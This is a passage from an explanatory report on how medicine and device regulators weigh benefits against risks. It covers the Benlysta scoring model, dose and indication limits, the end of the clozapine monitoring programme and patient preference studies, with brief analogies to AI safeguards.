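That last item covered tumours, problems with vaccines and harm in pregnancy. The assessors had given it 16 of the 100 weighting points, and they scored it by judgement because no such events had occurred in the trials. They scored the 10 mg dose zero, so it lost all 16 points, while the 1 mg dose lost fewer than 2.

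When the group reduced that weight to zero, the 10 mg dose scored highest, with 46 points against 33 for each of the others. Angelis and Phillips put its lead over the 1 mg dose at 6 points in one passage, but their totals imply 13, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The regulators agreed that the benefits of the 10 mg dose were large enough. Three months later, the CHMP recommended approval without having seen the model.

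Building the model helped the regulators see what they disagreed about. Some were counting a danger that others thought too speculative to count, which in ordinary discussion had sounded like a general disagreement about safety. The regulators themselves decided to drop the danger, and that decision is debatable because trials often miss harms that are rare or take years to appear. They could have kept the potential harms in the model with a low probability, since the method allows assessors to multiply the value of an effect by its probability. The published assessment did stress the need for a long-term follow-up study.

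### The case against scoring

The EMA's 2007 report had already set out the main objections. Scores "may convey a misleading feeling of precision", since 62 against 60 looks like a measurement even when both totals rest on rough judgements. A simple model also hides uncertainty by using a single figure for each effect. Companies and regulators might choose very different weights and end up arguing about those instead of the medicine. Finally, assessors would need to spend time building a new model for almost every product.

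Phillips's team had a good answer to the complaint about how long the method takes. Assessors in earlier trials had worked on cases that were new to them, whereas the field-test participants already knew their drugs and finished in a day. The team's experience with drug companies also suggested that the effort roughly halves once people know what to expect.

It answered the questions about precision and weights by saying that assessors can change a figure and see whether the decision changes. For the fictional arthritis drug, the combined weight on harms was about 43 out of 100, and it would have to rise to about 74 before placebo scored higher than the drug. A company and a regulator could therefore disagree widely about the weights and still reach the same decision, whereas in the painkiller example even a small disagreement could change it. In both cases they would know how much their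 disagreement mattered, which is hard to tell from a written argument.

This is persuasive only up to a point. The 2007 working group warned that changing one weight at a time can mislead, because the effects and their weights may depend on one another. The Benlysta group had a related problem. It realised that it had counted some patients twice, once for a modest improvement and again for a large one, and had to redefine the two effects so that they no longer overlapped.

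A model can also produce a result that few would accept at face value. In an example Angelis and Phillips mention, two drugs for overactive bladder scored worse than placebo because their benefits were small to modest, while the placebo combined a small benefit with a high safety score. Doctors could conclude that the drugs are not worth taking or that the weights do not reflect how much the condition bothers patients, and the scores alone cannot settle which is right.

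The method also does not settle whose weights to use. The EMA's 2011 report points out that companies, regulators, doctors and patients all make decisions about medicines and probably do not share the same values. It says the only guidance decision theory gives on this question is that the decision-maker's values are the ones that count.

### Why routine practice stayed with the table

By 2012 the project team was recommending full MCDA models mainly for difficult or contentious cases, where the balance could go either way. In the slides *EMA benefit/risk project*, Pignatti raised the possibility of adding the effects table to all the report templates and asked when MCDA would be suitable. The EMA piloted the table from January 2013 to May 2014, according to a presentation by Kouroumalis. Since 2015 it has asked companies to include one in applications for new active substances and for important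 new uses of existing medicines. The EMA does not require MCDA models, but it will review any that companies submit.

The table put the key results in one place, which solved the most practical problem the field tests had exposed. It takes little work to produce, and assessors with different values can agree on its contents. Unlike the FDA's framework, the EMA's table mainly gives the sizes of the effects and leaves the reasoning to the surrounding text.

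Angelis and Phillips suggest that the use of scoring is also limited because regulators seem sensitive about disclosing their value judgements. CHMP meetings are closed and have no transcripts, and the published reports do not explain how members reached their decisions. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether any company's model has ever influenced an approval.

Even in the structured reports, assessors have described uncertainties inconsistently. Zafiropoulos and colleagues studied 64 reports on cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2017, including 18 with conditional or exceptional approvals, and identified 263 uncertainties. Assessors sometimes named the missing evidence, sometimes its consequence and sometimes what the company should do next. A phrase such as "overall survival is uncertain" might leave readers wondering why, how uncertain it was and whether anyone planned to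 find out.

The researchers propose that assessors state the cause, subject and type of each uncertainty, and how they will deal with it. For Caprelsa's effect on the heart, the cause would be the short trial, the subject long-term safety, and the type a lack of information. The assessors might deal with it through a warning to doctors or a further study. The researchers have so far discussed the scheme with only two experienced assessors and say it needs further testing.

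International thinking has moved in much the same direction as the EMA. In 1998 the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings together regulators, companies and academics, called it frustrating that there was "no defined and tested algorithm" for combining benefits and risks. Its latest guidance, *Benefit-risk balance for medicinal products* (2025), recommends a structured framework for every assessment but does not ask for an algorithm, and treats further quantitative analysis as optional. Regulators can decide without a quantitative model when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, or the reverse, but should consider one when the balance is marginal or very uncertain, provided that the data and method are sound. They should fix the plan of analysis in advance and publish the assumptions. The final decision is still "a judgement call" based on all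 the evidence.

Regulators who follow this advice use models only for close decisions, where the totals are least dependable because a small change in the weights can reverse the result. They should therefore pay more attention to which weights would reverse it than to which option scores highest. In the Benlysta case, five people did this and found that they were arguing about a harm that had not yet happened.

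## What if a safety measure takes away part of the benefit?

Regulators can approve a drug at a lower dose than the company proposed, for fewer patients, or only through certain pharmacies, and they can later take it off the market. Each of these steps reduces the risk but can also deprive patients of some or all of the benefit. They are the closest equivalent in medicine to a safeguard that makes an AI model less useful.

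Often a warning on the label is enough. It doesn't change the treatment, so patients can still get the full benefit if they and their doctors understand the risk. The harder cases are those where the risk stays too high even with a clear warning.

### A lower dose

Both the benefit and the harm of a drug usually grow with the dose, but not at the same rate. Suppose a company tests a new drug for joint pain at three doses, with these invented results:

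| Daily dose | Patients with substantial relief, per 100 | Patients with serious bleeding, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mg | 60 | 6 |
| 20 mg | 56 | 2 |
| 10 mg | 30 | 1 |

If the dose is cut from 40 mg to 20 mg, 4 fewer patients in every 100 get relief and 4 fewer have a serious bleed, which most people would think a good trade. If it is cut again to 10 mg, another 26 lose their relief and only 1 more avoids a serious bleed, so the 10 mg dose is probably the wrong choice even though it is the safest of the three.

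A regulator could reasonably find that the benefits outweigh the risks at all three doses, so that finding alone isn't enough to choose among them. The regulator also has to compare each dose with the next to see what would be gained and lost by changing. The regulators who modelled Benlysta compared its 10 mg and 1 mg doses this way.

Evidence that a lower dose "maintains meaningful benefit" and has a more acceptable risk profile can support FDA approval of a drug with serious risks. The lower dose can be less effective than the higher one, but the company needs evidence of how much benefit remains. The FDA advises companies to collect data throughout development on how both the effect and the side effects change with the dose. A company that has tested only one dose cannot say how much benefit would remain at a lower one, and the FDA does not let extra modelling make up for trials that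 failed to study ways of reducing the risk.

### A narrower indication

A lower dose may slightly reduce the benefit for every patient, while a narrower indication removes it entirely for some patients and leaves the rest with the full effect. The FDA can approve a drug for a group of patients, such as one defined by age, disease severity, genes or medical history, if the benefits outweigh the risks for that group, even if they don't for everyone with the disease.

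One of the FDA's hypothetical devices shows when this works well. A company has developed a brain implant that copies the memories of people with dementia onto a chip. Surgeons must remove some brain tissue to fit it, and the surgery alone carries an 8% risk of serious harm. Afterwards, patients can no longer access whatever natural memory they had left. In the trial, people with early dementia improved significantly, while those with advanced dementia improved very little.

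If 1,000 patients, half in the early stages and half in the later ones, all had the operation, about 80 would suffer serious harm from the surgery. Limiting the device to the early stages would cut that to about 40, and the 500 patients who went without it would give up only a minimal improvement. The FDA says it would probably approve the device if the label prominently stated the 8% risk of serious harm and only highly trained physicians could implant it.

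Patients who qualified under the narrower indication would still face the device's risks. Early-stage patients gain most by having the implant soon, so they live with its risks the longest. The FDA notes that the patients who stand to benefit most also take on the most risk.

Narrowing an indication helps only if doctors can tell which patients are more likely to benefit or be harmed. They could not do that with the FDA's implant for a severe chronic condition. Arbitrarily excluding half of those patients would halve both the total harm and the total benefit, and the remaining patients would face the same odds.

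### The risk a manufacturer leaves in

Device makers face this trade-off before regulators do, while they can still change the design. Many follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks that medical devices pose to people, property and the environment. The FDA recognises the standard, and its device guidance has an appendix on how the guidance relates to it.

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer identifies its device's hazards, estimates and evaluates the risk from each, controls those risks, and monitors whether the controls work for as long as the device is in use. It has to decide whether each remaining risk is acceptable and also whether the overall residual risk is acceptable, because small risks add up. A device with ten independent hazards, each with a 0.5% chance of harming the patient, has nearly a 5% chance of causing at least one of those harms.

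The manufacturer makes these decisions first, and FDA reviewers then evaluate them, directly or indirectly, as part of the application. They look at how the company estimated the risks, what it did to control them and why it accepted the risks that remained. By that stage the FDA expects the device to offer "the most benefit for the least amount of risk".

A designer sometimes has to choose between avoiding a risk and keeping a benefit. In one of the FDA's simplified real cases, the existing treatment worked very well but made it harder for patients to move around. A company offered an implant that did not limit their mobility and gave significantly better function, but caused different adverse events. The FDA approved it because training and labelling could reduce the new risks, and because doctors could go back to the existing treatment if the implant eventually failed.

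Some safety measures take away no benefit. Another hypothetical device holds a larger implant in place. In a trial of more than 200 patients, none of the larger implants moved within a year. Operations of this kind carry about a 1% risk of death, but the FDA counts only the risk that the supporting device adds, because surgeons fit it during an operation that the patient would have had anyway.

### Withdrawal and return

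Withdrawing a product from the market removes all of its risk and all of its benefit. The FDA says it rarely goes that far, and the history of clozapine shows what patients can lose. Clozapine is an antipsychotic drug for schizophrenia. It can cause severe neutropenia, a sharp drop in neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight infection. Patients can then die of infections that a healthy person would recover from.

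Finland introduced clozapine in 1975. Within six months, 17 patients had developed agranulocytosis, an extreme loss of infection-fighting white blood cells, and 8 of them had died. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several countries withdrew the drug and that the United States did not approve it until 1989.

Clozapine came back because it helps people whom other drugs do not. Up to a third of people with schizophrenia either fail to respond to at least two other antipsychotics or relapse after responding at first, and it is still the only drug the FDA has approved for them. Doctors had also found that they could make it safer by testing patients' blood regularly and stopping the drug if their neutrophils fell too far. American approval came with registries in which the manufacturers recorded the results. Finland,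 where the deaths occurred, now has the highest rate of clozapine prescribing in the world.

Clozapine still carries a risk of death. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer guide to medicines, reports that the FDA found 13 studies which together put the risk of severe neutropenia at about 1%, with a death rate of up to 6% among those affected. That implies at most about 6 deaths for every 10,000 people who take the drug. In Finland, nearly half of the affected patients died. Early detection probably explains much of the improvement, but the Finnish doctors counted only the most extreme cases, which may account for some of the difference.

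For patients who needed clozapine while it was off the market, the relevant comparison was between a dangerous drug with blood tests and no effective treatment. The tests only had to reduce the risk enough to make taking clozapine better than going without it.

### The American rule on restricted distribution

A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) is a safety programme that the FDA can require so that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. It may involve only a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. The strictest kind controls who can prescribe, dispense and receive the drug, through requirements legally known as "elements to assure safe use".

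Congress listed six such elements in the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*. The FDA can require special training or certification for doctors, and certification for pharmacies. It can limit the drug to settings such as hospitals, or require pharmacists to see evidence of safe use, such as a laboratory result, before dispensing it. It can also require doctors to monitor each patient, or to enrol each patient in a registry.

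The FDA may impose these controls only on an effective drug that carries a risk of serious harm, and only if it would otherwise refuse or withdraw approval. If the drug is already on sale without them, the FDA must also find that milder measures, such as leaflets, are not enough. It therefore cannot restrict a drug just because doing so would make it somewhat safer.

The controls must also be "commensurate with the specific serious risk" on the drug's label, and within 30 days the FDA must publish an explanation of how the controls will reduce that risk. A general sense that the drug is dangerous would not justify a registry.

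Congress also required that the controls, considering the drug's risk, not be "unduly burdensome on patient access to the drug". The FDA must consider in particular patients with serious or life-threatening illnesses, patients who have trouble getting health care, such as those in rural areas, and patients with functional limitations. If a drug requires specially trained doctors, any willing doctor in a remote area must be able to get the training at reasonable cost, for example online.

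A separate, weaker provision covers the work that the controls create for hospitals and pharmacies. The FDA must limit this work "to the extent practicable" by making its programmes similar to one another and compatible with existing drug distribution. Patients' access has firmer protection, although the word "unduly" leaves plenty of room for argument. The law does not specify how many patients may go without treatment for each injury that a programme prevents.

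A safety programme does not have to be permanent. The manufacturer must assess it after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year, and may propose changing or removing any part of it at any time. The FDA must periodically check, with advice from an outside committee, that the controls keep the drug safe without unduly restricting access, and modify them in light of what it learns. Congress also barred manufacturers from using the controls to block or delay a competitor's generic version.

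### How the clozapine programme ended

In September 2015 the FDA replaced the separate clozapine registries with a single REMS. Patients had blood tests every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that. Doctors entered the results in a central database, which pharmacists had to check before dispensing the drug. According to *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, the pharmacy withheld clozapine if the record was out of date. A patient with healthy blood could therefore lose treatment because of missing paperwork.

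It is hard to say how many did. The trade publication Citeline reported in *Is A Clozapine REMS Still Needed?* that technical and operational problems had kept the programme from ever being fully in force. The FDA extended the first deadlines for doctors and pharmacies within two months of approval, and in 2023 it was still choosing not to enforce certain requirements (FDA, *Information on Clozapine*, 2025). Pharmacists could also use special exceptions to dispense clozapine when a patient had not met every condition.

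In a briefing document for its advisers, the FDA originally wrote that enforcing all of the requirements could have withheld or delayed treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year. The FDA (2024) then issued a correction that replaced this estimate with a statement that the exceptions had allowed 64,208 patients to get clozapine. These figures suggest that strict enforcement would have done a lot of harm, but neither is a count of people who went without the drug, so they don't show how much harm the programme did in practice.

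Two committees of outside advisers met on 19 November 2024 to consider the programme. According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), they voted 14 to 1 that safe use did not require doctors to record blood counts, or pharmacists to verify them, through the REMS. By the same margin, they voted that compulsory education for health workers was unnecessary. Members who voted against the requirements said these created undue barriers to treatment without adding much safety. They also said that doctors already managed comparable risks from other drugs, including cancer drugs, without such paperwork.

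Some members thought that doctors would miss some blood tests without the programme, but accepted this because keeping it might leave some patients' schizophrenia untreated. Several also worried about a drawback unrelated to access: the programme drew so much attention to neutropenia that doctors lost sight of clozapine's other dangers, such as inflammation of the heart muscle and severe constipation. One dissenter, however, saw a case for keeping the checks in the first 18 weeks, when the risk of neutropenia is highest, provided that pharmacies could bypass them in an emergency.

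Doctors who prescribed clozapine were less hostile. In *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*, a national survey, two-thirds of responding prescribers said the programme's good features outweighed the bad. The survey is good evidence that the system was workable for people who used it, but weak evidence about doctors who had looked at the requirements and decided not to prescribe the drug.

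The FDA's own review covered 20 years of data and drew on published studies, adverse event reports, and research with Brigham and Women's Hospital and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The agency wanted to know whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether health professionals now understood it better, and to what extent they monitored their patients. It found that the risk was still greatest in the first months and never reached zero. It also found that health professionals understood the risk better and that medical training covered it more widely. In the manufacturers' surveys, prescribers answered 86% of questions about the risk correctly in 2017 and 93% in 2024.

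On 24 February 2025 the FDA said it no longer expected anyone to take part in the programme, and it formally ended the programme on 13 June. The FDA (2025) concluded that the label and a new patient leaflet were enough to keep the benefits greater than the risk of severe neutropenia, and expected the change to improve access. It still recommends the same blood tests and removed only the requirement to document them in a central database.

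Considering the blood tests and the database separately made the decision much easier. The tests protect patients because a doctor has to know that the count has fallen before acting on it. The database could protect a patient only by making a doctor carry out a test he or she would otherwise have skipped. Removing the database relieved only part of the burden, because patients still have to travel for frequent blood tests. *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* cites a study in which the tests were the main reason for stopping the drug, particularly when people moved into nursing homes.

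Prescribing has risen since, though not suddenly. Preusch and colleagues studied the records of 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder at 62 American health-care organisations. For every 10,000 patients they followed for a month, doctors started an average of 9.86 on clozapine before the change and 14.99 after it. By April 2026 the rate had reached 26.45. The share of patients taking the drug rose from about 6% to 7%.

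The rate rose even though the number of patients starting clozapine each month fell slightly, from 154 to 140, because the number of patients in the records fell much faster. The patients who remained in the records may have differed from those who dropped out. The researchers had no comparison group and say they cannot tell whether ending the programme caused the rise.

An estimated 20% to 30% of people with schizophrenia might benefit from clozapine, but fewer than 10% of American patients generally get it. Even a generous reading of the safety programme's effect leaves most of this gap unexplained. *Clozapine prescribing in treatment-resistant schizophrenia*, a review of research from several countries, found that clinicians often lacked experience with the drug and were afraid of its side effects. Removing a database does not fix either problem. In a survey of 155 psychiatric nurses,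 only about a fifth said they were likely to prescribe clozapine once the programme had ended.

### With the measure and without it

In each of these cases, the useful comparison is between the product with the safety measure and the product without it. The harm the measure prevents is weighed against the benefit it takes away. Harms and benefits that would be the same either way can be left out, as the risk of surgery was for the supporting device.

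The alternative to a safety measure can change over time. In 1989 the alternative to clozapine with compulsory monitoring was no clozapine, so the monitoring requirement let American patients get a drug they would not otherwise have had. By 2025 the alternative was clozapine with the same tests recommended but not required, and with better-informed doctors. The advisers thought compulsory monitoring was by then mostly hindering treatment.

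American law requires regulators to decide whether the controls are necessary for a drug's benefits to outweigh its risks, which doesn't quite require making this comparison in full. If clozapine's benefits outweigh its risks without the database, the FDA has grounds to remove the database even if it still prevents an occasional death. The FDA could therefore end the programme even though it had withdrawn its only estimate of how many people the programme had kept from treatment.

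A full comparison would need the number of people the database keeps off clozapine. Suppose, with invented figures, that the database prevents 2 deaths from infection among every 10,000 people who take the drug, and that the trouble it causes keeps another 1,000 people from taking it. If 1 in 500 of those 1,000 people dies for lack of clozapine, the database leads to as many deaths as it prevents. Others would also go on living with delusions that the drug might have relieved. The database would have records of the 10,000 people who took clozapine but not of most of the 1,000 who never started.

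## How is patients' willingness to accept risk measured and used?

Judging the clozapine database means comparing a few deaths from infection with years of untreated delusions. People with schizophrenia may weigh those outcomes differently from doctors, companies or regulators, and the scoring methods described earlier cannot determine whose view should count. Regulators can at least find out what patients think, and researchers have developed ways to quantify their views.

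The FDA calls the result patient preference information. Its guidance for device makers, *Patient Preference Information* (2016), defines this as an assessment of how desirable or acceptable patients find specified alternatives, or the outcomes and other features that differ between treatments. The assessment can be in words or numbers, but it has to involve a comparison. A patient who tells a public meeting that a drug changed her life gives the agency useful input but doesn't show what she would give up for the drug.

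A patient-reported outcome, such as a pain score, is a patient's own account of their health, without a doctor's interpretation. Someone with arthritis might rate her pain at 7 out of 10 before treatment and 4 afterwards. These scores show how much the treatment helped, but not whether she would accept weaker hands in return for the relief. Preference studies are designed to answer that kind of question.

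Not every product needs such a study. Nearly everyone will want a safe antibiotic that cures their infection, for example. The FDA expects preference information to help most when no treatment is clearly best for everyone, when the evidence is very uncertain, or when patients disagree with one another or with their doctors.

Researchers mostly study patients' preferences by asking about hypothetical treatments, because they can't observe patients choosing a product that is still under review. The answers are called stated preferences. The FDA's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies* is a draft guideline for medicines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common technical rules. The guideline covers only stated preferences.

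### The discrete-choice experiment

In a discrete-choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments that differ in several ways, and researchers work out from the choices how much each difference matters to them. For example, a company developing an obesity implant could use one to learn what risk patients would accept.

The researchers first decide which features, or attributes, to include. They read earlier studies and interview patients, who might mention weight loss, complications, recovery time and the scar. People cannot compare a dozen features at once, so the researchers keep the few that matter most. If they leave out an important risk, the FDA may give the study little weight. *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the FDA wants studies meant to inform its decisions to leave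 out cost, which is irrelevant to those decisions.

Each attribute then needs a set of levels. For simplicity, suppose the researchers use only two attributes: weight loss of 5%, 10% or 20% of body weight, and a risk of serious complications between 1% and 4%. The levels should cover whatever the trial might plausibly find, because the FDA generally does not accept conclusions about levels that the preference study did not include. The preference study in this example could not show whether patients would accept a 10% risk.

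The researchers combine the levels into pairs of imaginary implants and ask each participant to choose one implant from each of perhaps ten pairs. They have to vary the combinations because, if the implant with the greater weight loss were always 3 points riskier, they could not tell whether people who rejected it cared a lot about complications or very little about weight.

Finally, the researchers estimate the weights. A common approach gives each implant a score, V, equal to the value of its weight loss minus the disvalue of its risk, and assumes that a higher score makes people more likely to choose it:

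Share choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(A) − V(B)))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives an even split. As the gap grows, the share approaches 0 or 100% but never reaches either, which allows for people who weigh things differently or answer carelessly.

Suppose losing 10% of body weight is worth 0.5, losing 20% is worth 1.0, and each percentage point of complications costs 0.25. Implant B offers a 10% loss with a 1% risk, so it scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Implant A offers a 20% loss, and the researchers vary its risk:

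| Risk of complications with A | Score of A | Score of B | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 56% |
| 3% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 4% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 44% |

In a real study, researchers start with the choices in the right-hand column and use a computer to find the weights that best reproduce them across all the questions. Here, participants split evenly when A is 2 points riskier than B, so that extra risk must exactly offset the value of losing another 10% of body weight.

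### Maximum acceptable risk

The same weights give the maximum acceptable risk, which is the largest added risk that people would accept in return for a stated benefit. Take an implant that produces a 10% weight loss and adds r percentage points of serious complications. Its score compared with no treatment is 0.5 − 0.25r. Patients gain from the implant as long as that is above zero, and they are indifferent when 0.25r = 0.5, which makes r equal to 2. In general:

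Maximum acceptable risk = value of the benefit ÷ disvalue of one unit of risk

Patients with these weights would therefore accept up to 2 percentage points of serious complications for a 10% weight loss. By their own standards, the implant would be worth having if the trial found 1.2 points, but not if it found 3.

The individual weights have no natural unit. If participants answered more consistently, the estimates might be 1.0 and 0.5 instead of 0.5 and 0.25, but the ratio would still be 2. Researchers can also reverse the calculation to find the smallest benefit that would justify a known risk. Three points of complications lower an implant's value by 0.75, so the implant would have to reduce weight by at least 15% to compensate.

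All this assumes that each extra point of risk is equally bad, but people may not feel that way. If the first point reduced an option's value by 0.4 and each later one by 0.2, the 10% weight loss would offset 1.5 points of risk instead of 2. Researchers can check by estimating a separate weight for each level of risk, but this takes more answers to get precise results.

The threshold technique is a simpler method that doesn't use weights. The researcher describes a treatment, keeps the benefit fixed and raises the risk until the participant would turn the treatment down. Hogan Lovells describes a study that used this technique with 142 patients. It concerned a machine for haemodialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. The manufacturer wanted clearance for patients to use the machine at home with no caregiver present. This is riskier, but patients were willing to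 accept the added risk because treatment would be easier to get, and the FDA cleared the new use.

### The obesity survey

The best-known preference study in device regulation was an FDA-sponsored study of obesity treatments. Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) published the results in *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*. The researchers surveyed 540 people with obesity about the trade-offs they would accept among treatments' effectiveness, safety and other features, according to BioCentury's *FDA integrating patient preference into device decisions*. RTI, the research institute that worked with the FDA on the study, says they estimated the highest risk of death that patients would accept for a given weight loss, and the smallest weight loss that would make a device's risks worth taking. The FDA built a tool to calculate this minimum weight loss.

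In January 2015, the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that sends electrical pulses to block signals in the vagus nerve, which connects the brain and the stomach. Maestro had missed the endpoints of its pivotal trial, the main study supporting the application, but the agency relied in part on the survey's finding that people with obesity would take more risk in exchange for weight loss, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving Obesity Device*.

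The approval covered only some people with obesity, which starts at a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 30. BioCentury's *FDA uses patient preference data to approve obesity device* (2015) reports that patients needed an index of at least 40, or at least 35 with an obesity-related condition. They also had to have failed to lose weight in a supervised programme within the past five years.

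RTI says this was the first time a patient preference study affected the approval of a new device. RTI helped run the study, so it has an interest in that claim, but the FDA also treats the case as a landmark.

The survey could show whether the trial required more weight loss than patients would have. Only the trial could show whether Maestro worked, because it measured how much weight patients lost. Suppose the target had been a 10% weight loss and an implant achieved 8%. On the invented weights above, an 8% loss is worth 0.4, so patients would accept up to a 1.6-point risk of serious complications for it. An implant with a 1-point risk would therefore have been worth having even though it failed its trial.

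Researchers fix the endpoint before a trial so that nobody can redefine success after seeing the results, and using a survey to excuse a missed endpoint looks like doing just that. It helps that the FDA, not the manufacturer, sponsored this survey, and that it covered obesity treatments in general. But it would be better to ask patients first and design the trial around their answers. Hogan Lovells reports that one company did this for a new system for placing ear tubes in children, using a study of parents' preferences to set the trial's main endpoint.

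### Why the answers can mislead

A survey respondent who accepts an implant with a 2% risk of complications may change his mind when a surgeon hands him the consent form, because the survey choice had no consequences. The FDA calls this hypothetical bias and notes that studies of real choices avoid it. Real choices can mislead too, because they depend on what patients can afford. A patient who stops taking clozapine because of the blood tests may think the drug isn't worth the trouble, or may be unable to pay for the bus to the clinic.

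Answers also depend on how researchers describe the risk. "Doubles your risk of a stroke" may sound more alarming than "raises your risk of a stroke from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000", though both can describe the same treatment. The FDA recommends giving the actual numbers as well as, or instead of, the relative change. It advises against relying on words such as "low", which people interpret differently, and against using different denominators for different treatments. No single format works best for everyone, so the FDA suggests using several at once, such as "20 in 1,000", "2%" and a picture of 100 small figures with 2 coloured.

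Even a small effect of wording can change whether a device is judged acceptable. If gentler wording reduced the weight patients gave each percentage point of complication risk from 0.25 to 0.20, the maximum acceptable risk would rise from 2 points to 2.5. An implant with a risk of 2.2 points would then become acceptable, though the implant itself was the same.

Patients also differ, so an average may describe almost none of them. Suppose 70 patients in 100 would accept at most 1 point of added risk and the other 30 would accept up to 5. The average is 2.2 points. A regulator who relied on it would conclude that patients want a device that adds 2 points of risk, which 70 of them would refuse, and don't want one that adds 4 points, which 30 of them would accept.

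It is also hard to predict which patients will accept more risk. In its guidance on device decisions, the FDA notes that people with very severe diseases may accept more. Some people with a long-term illness have adapted to it and would take a risk only for a large benefit, while others are so worn down that they would take a big risk for a small improvement. The FDA's ICH draft leaves open whether patients with a more severe form of a disease will be more or less willing to tolerate a drug's risks. Researchers therefore have to sample enough people at every stage of the disease to compare the groups.

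Some patients cannot take part in preference studies. In the FDA's hypothetical memory implant case, the agency had evidence that many people with memory disorders would take significant risks to keep their memories, but it found risk tolerance hard to assess in people with advanced dementia. The FDA may consider the views of relatives and other carers when it reviews devices. The ICH draft treats carers' preferences as useful but different from patients' own, and does not discuss how to study them. *European groups weigh in on ICH E22 guideline on patient preference studies* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that a major European drug industry group has said preference studies need carers' input.

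### The current guidance

On 30 March 2026, the FDA replaced its 2016 device guidance with *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026). The definition of this information is unchanged, and companies still do not have to submit any. The older guidance dealt mainly with whether to allow a device onto the market. The new one also covers earlier and later stages, such as choosing what a trial should measure and deciding what to do about a device that violates regulations but that patients may want to keep. It includes an appendix on methods because companies had asked which ones the agency would accept.

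FDA reports that companies have been submitting more preference studies since 2016. Their influence on decisions is less clear. Hogan Lovells sees only a limited record of the agency relying on them, and advises companies to ask the FDA whether a study is likely to matter before they pay for one.

For medicines, there is still no final international guideline. ICH members endorsed the E22 draft for consultation on 19 November 2025, and the FDA issued it in February 2026 marked "Not for implementation". The final version is expected in 2027, according to *ICH E22*, a conference listing from the health economics society ISPOR. Eglovitch reports that European groups have questioned how far a study from one region can inform decisions in another. The draft leaves companies to justify such use case by case.

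### When patients want what the regulator refuses

The FDA treats patients' willingness to accept a risk as evidence, though not always as decisive evidence. In the example of the implant for a severe chronic condition, the company had shown that most patients would accept the risks for a 75% chance of benefit. The FDA counted this in the device's favour as one consideration among several.

With drugs, the FDA may refuse a product that some patients want. Imagine a drug for chronic pain that gives lasting relief to 100 of every 1,000 patients and permanently damages the livers of 60, and nobody can predict who will be in either group. In a survey, 250 of the 1,000 say they would take it. Some of them have tried everything else and may think a 10% chance of relief is worth a 6% chance of liver damage. But the FDA will not approve a drug that it expects to do more harm than good in the indicated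 population as a whole, and it could easily reach that conclusion here.

The argument for letting the 250 have the drug is that they would bear the risk themselves and everyone else could decline. This argument is strong if the people who take the drug are mostly those who understand it and want it, but approval can't guarantee that. Doctors could prescribe the drug to any of the 1,000, and many patients would take it on a doctor's suggestion without considering the odds. Some of the 60 injuries would then happen to people who would have refused the drug if they had known the odds.

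When patients differ in the risks they will accept, preference studies can sometimes point to a narrower indication, because willingness to accept risk may be linked to something a doctor can observe. For example, the FDA notes that patients with more pain and greater loss of function may find a treatment worthwhile when others do not. The agency could then approve the product only for those patients.

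The FDA makes more allowance for individual preferences when it assesses devices. Evidence that a significant number of reasonable, well-informed patients would accept a device's risks can count in the device's favour, even if many others would not. Ho and colleagues concluded that measuring differences between patients allows the agency to approve effective devices for those who tolerate more risk. The FDA's device guidance defines an unreasonable risk as one that "no set of reasonable patients" would accept in return for a probable benefit.

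By that definition, the risk of the pain treatment would not be unreasonable if it were a device, provided that at least some of the 250 willing patients were reasonable. The FDA could still refuse it, because a device must also produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for, and 1 in 10 might not be enough. If a device's risk is unreasonable by that definition, patients' preferences cannot justify approving it.

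Someone also has to decide which patients are reasonable. A person who misunderstood the odds clearly shouldn't count, but it's harder to decide about a desperate person who understood them. If regulators called patients unreasonable for accepting any risk the regulators disliked, the survey would add nothing to the regulators' own opinion.

Deferring to patients makes most sense when the person who accepts the risk is the one who may be harmed. A patient cannot consent to an infection on behalf of her neighbours. Similarly, most people who could be hurt by misuse of an AI model would not be its users.

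## How do regulators decide when the evidence is uncertain?

A patient who accepts a 2% risk of complications is relying on that estimate being right. It came from a trial that may have been small or short, or may have enrolled people unlike those who will use the product. Regulators therefore have to judge both what the estimates show and how far to trust them.

### Where the doubt comes from

Sampling error is the chance variation in a trial's result that comes from which patients were in it. If 50 of 100 patients improve on a new drug and 40 of 100 improve on a placebo, the difference is 10 percentage points, but with so few patients the true difference could plausibly be from about −4 to +24 points. With 1,000 patients in each group and the same percentages, the range narrows to about 6 to 14 points.

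Enrolling more patients would not remove most of the other uncertainties that the FDA lists in its drug guidance. If everyone in a trial was under 65, a larger trial of the same age group would still not show reviewers how the drug affects an 80-year-old with kidney disease. Participants who drop out may be the ones doing badly. Patients in ordinary care may take the drug with others that nobody tested alongside it. Follow-up may be too short to show late harms, as with Caprelsa's effects on the heart.

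The FDA's list of uncertainties also includes ways of controlling risk that have never been tested in a trial, or that worked in a trial but would be hard to carry out elsewhere. For example, technical problems kept the clozapine database programme from ever being fully in force, so anyone who had judged it in 2015 by its written rules would have been wrong about both how much protection it gave and how much burden it imposed.

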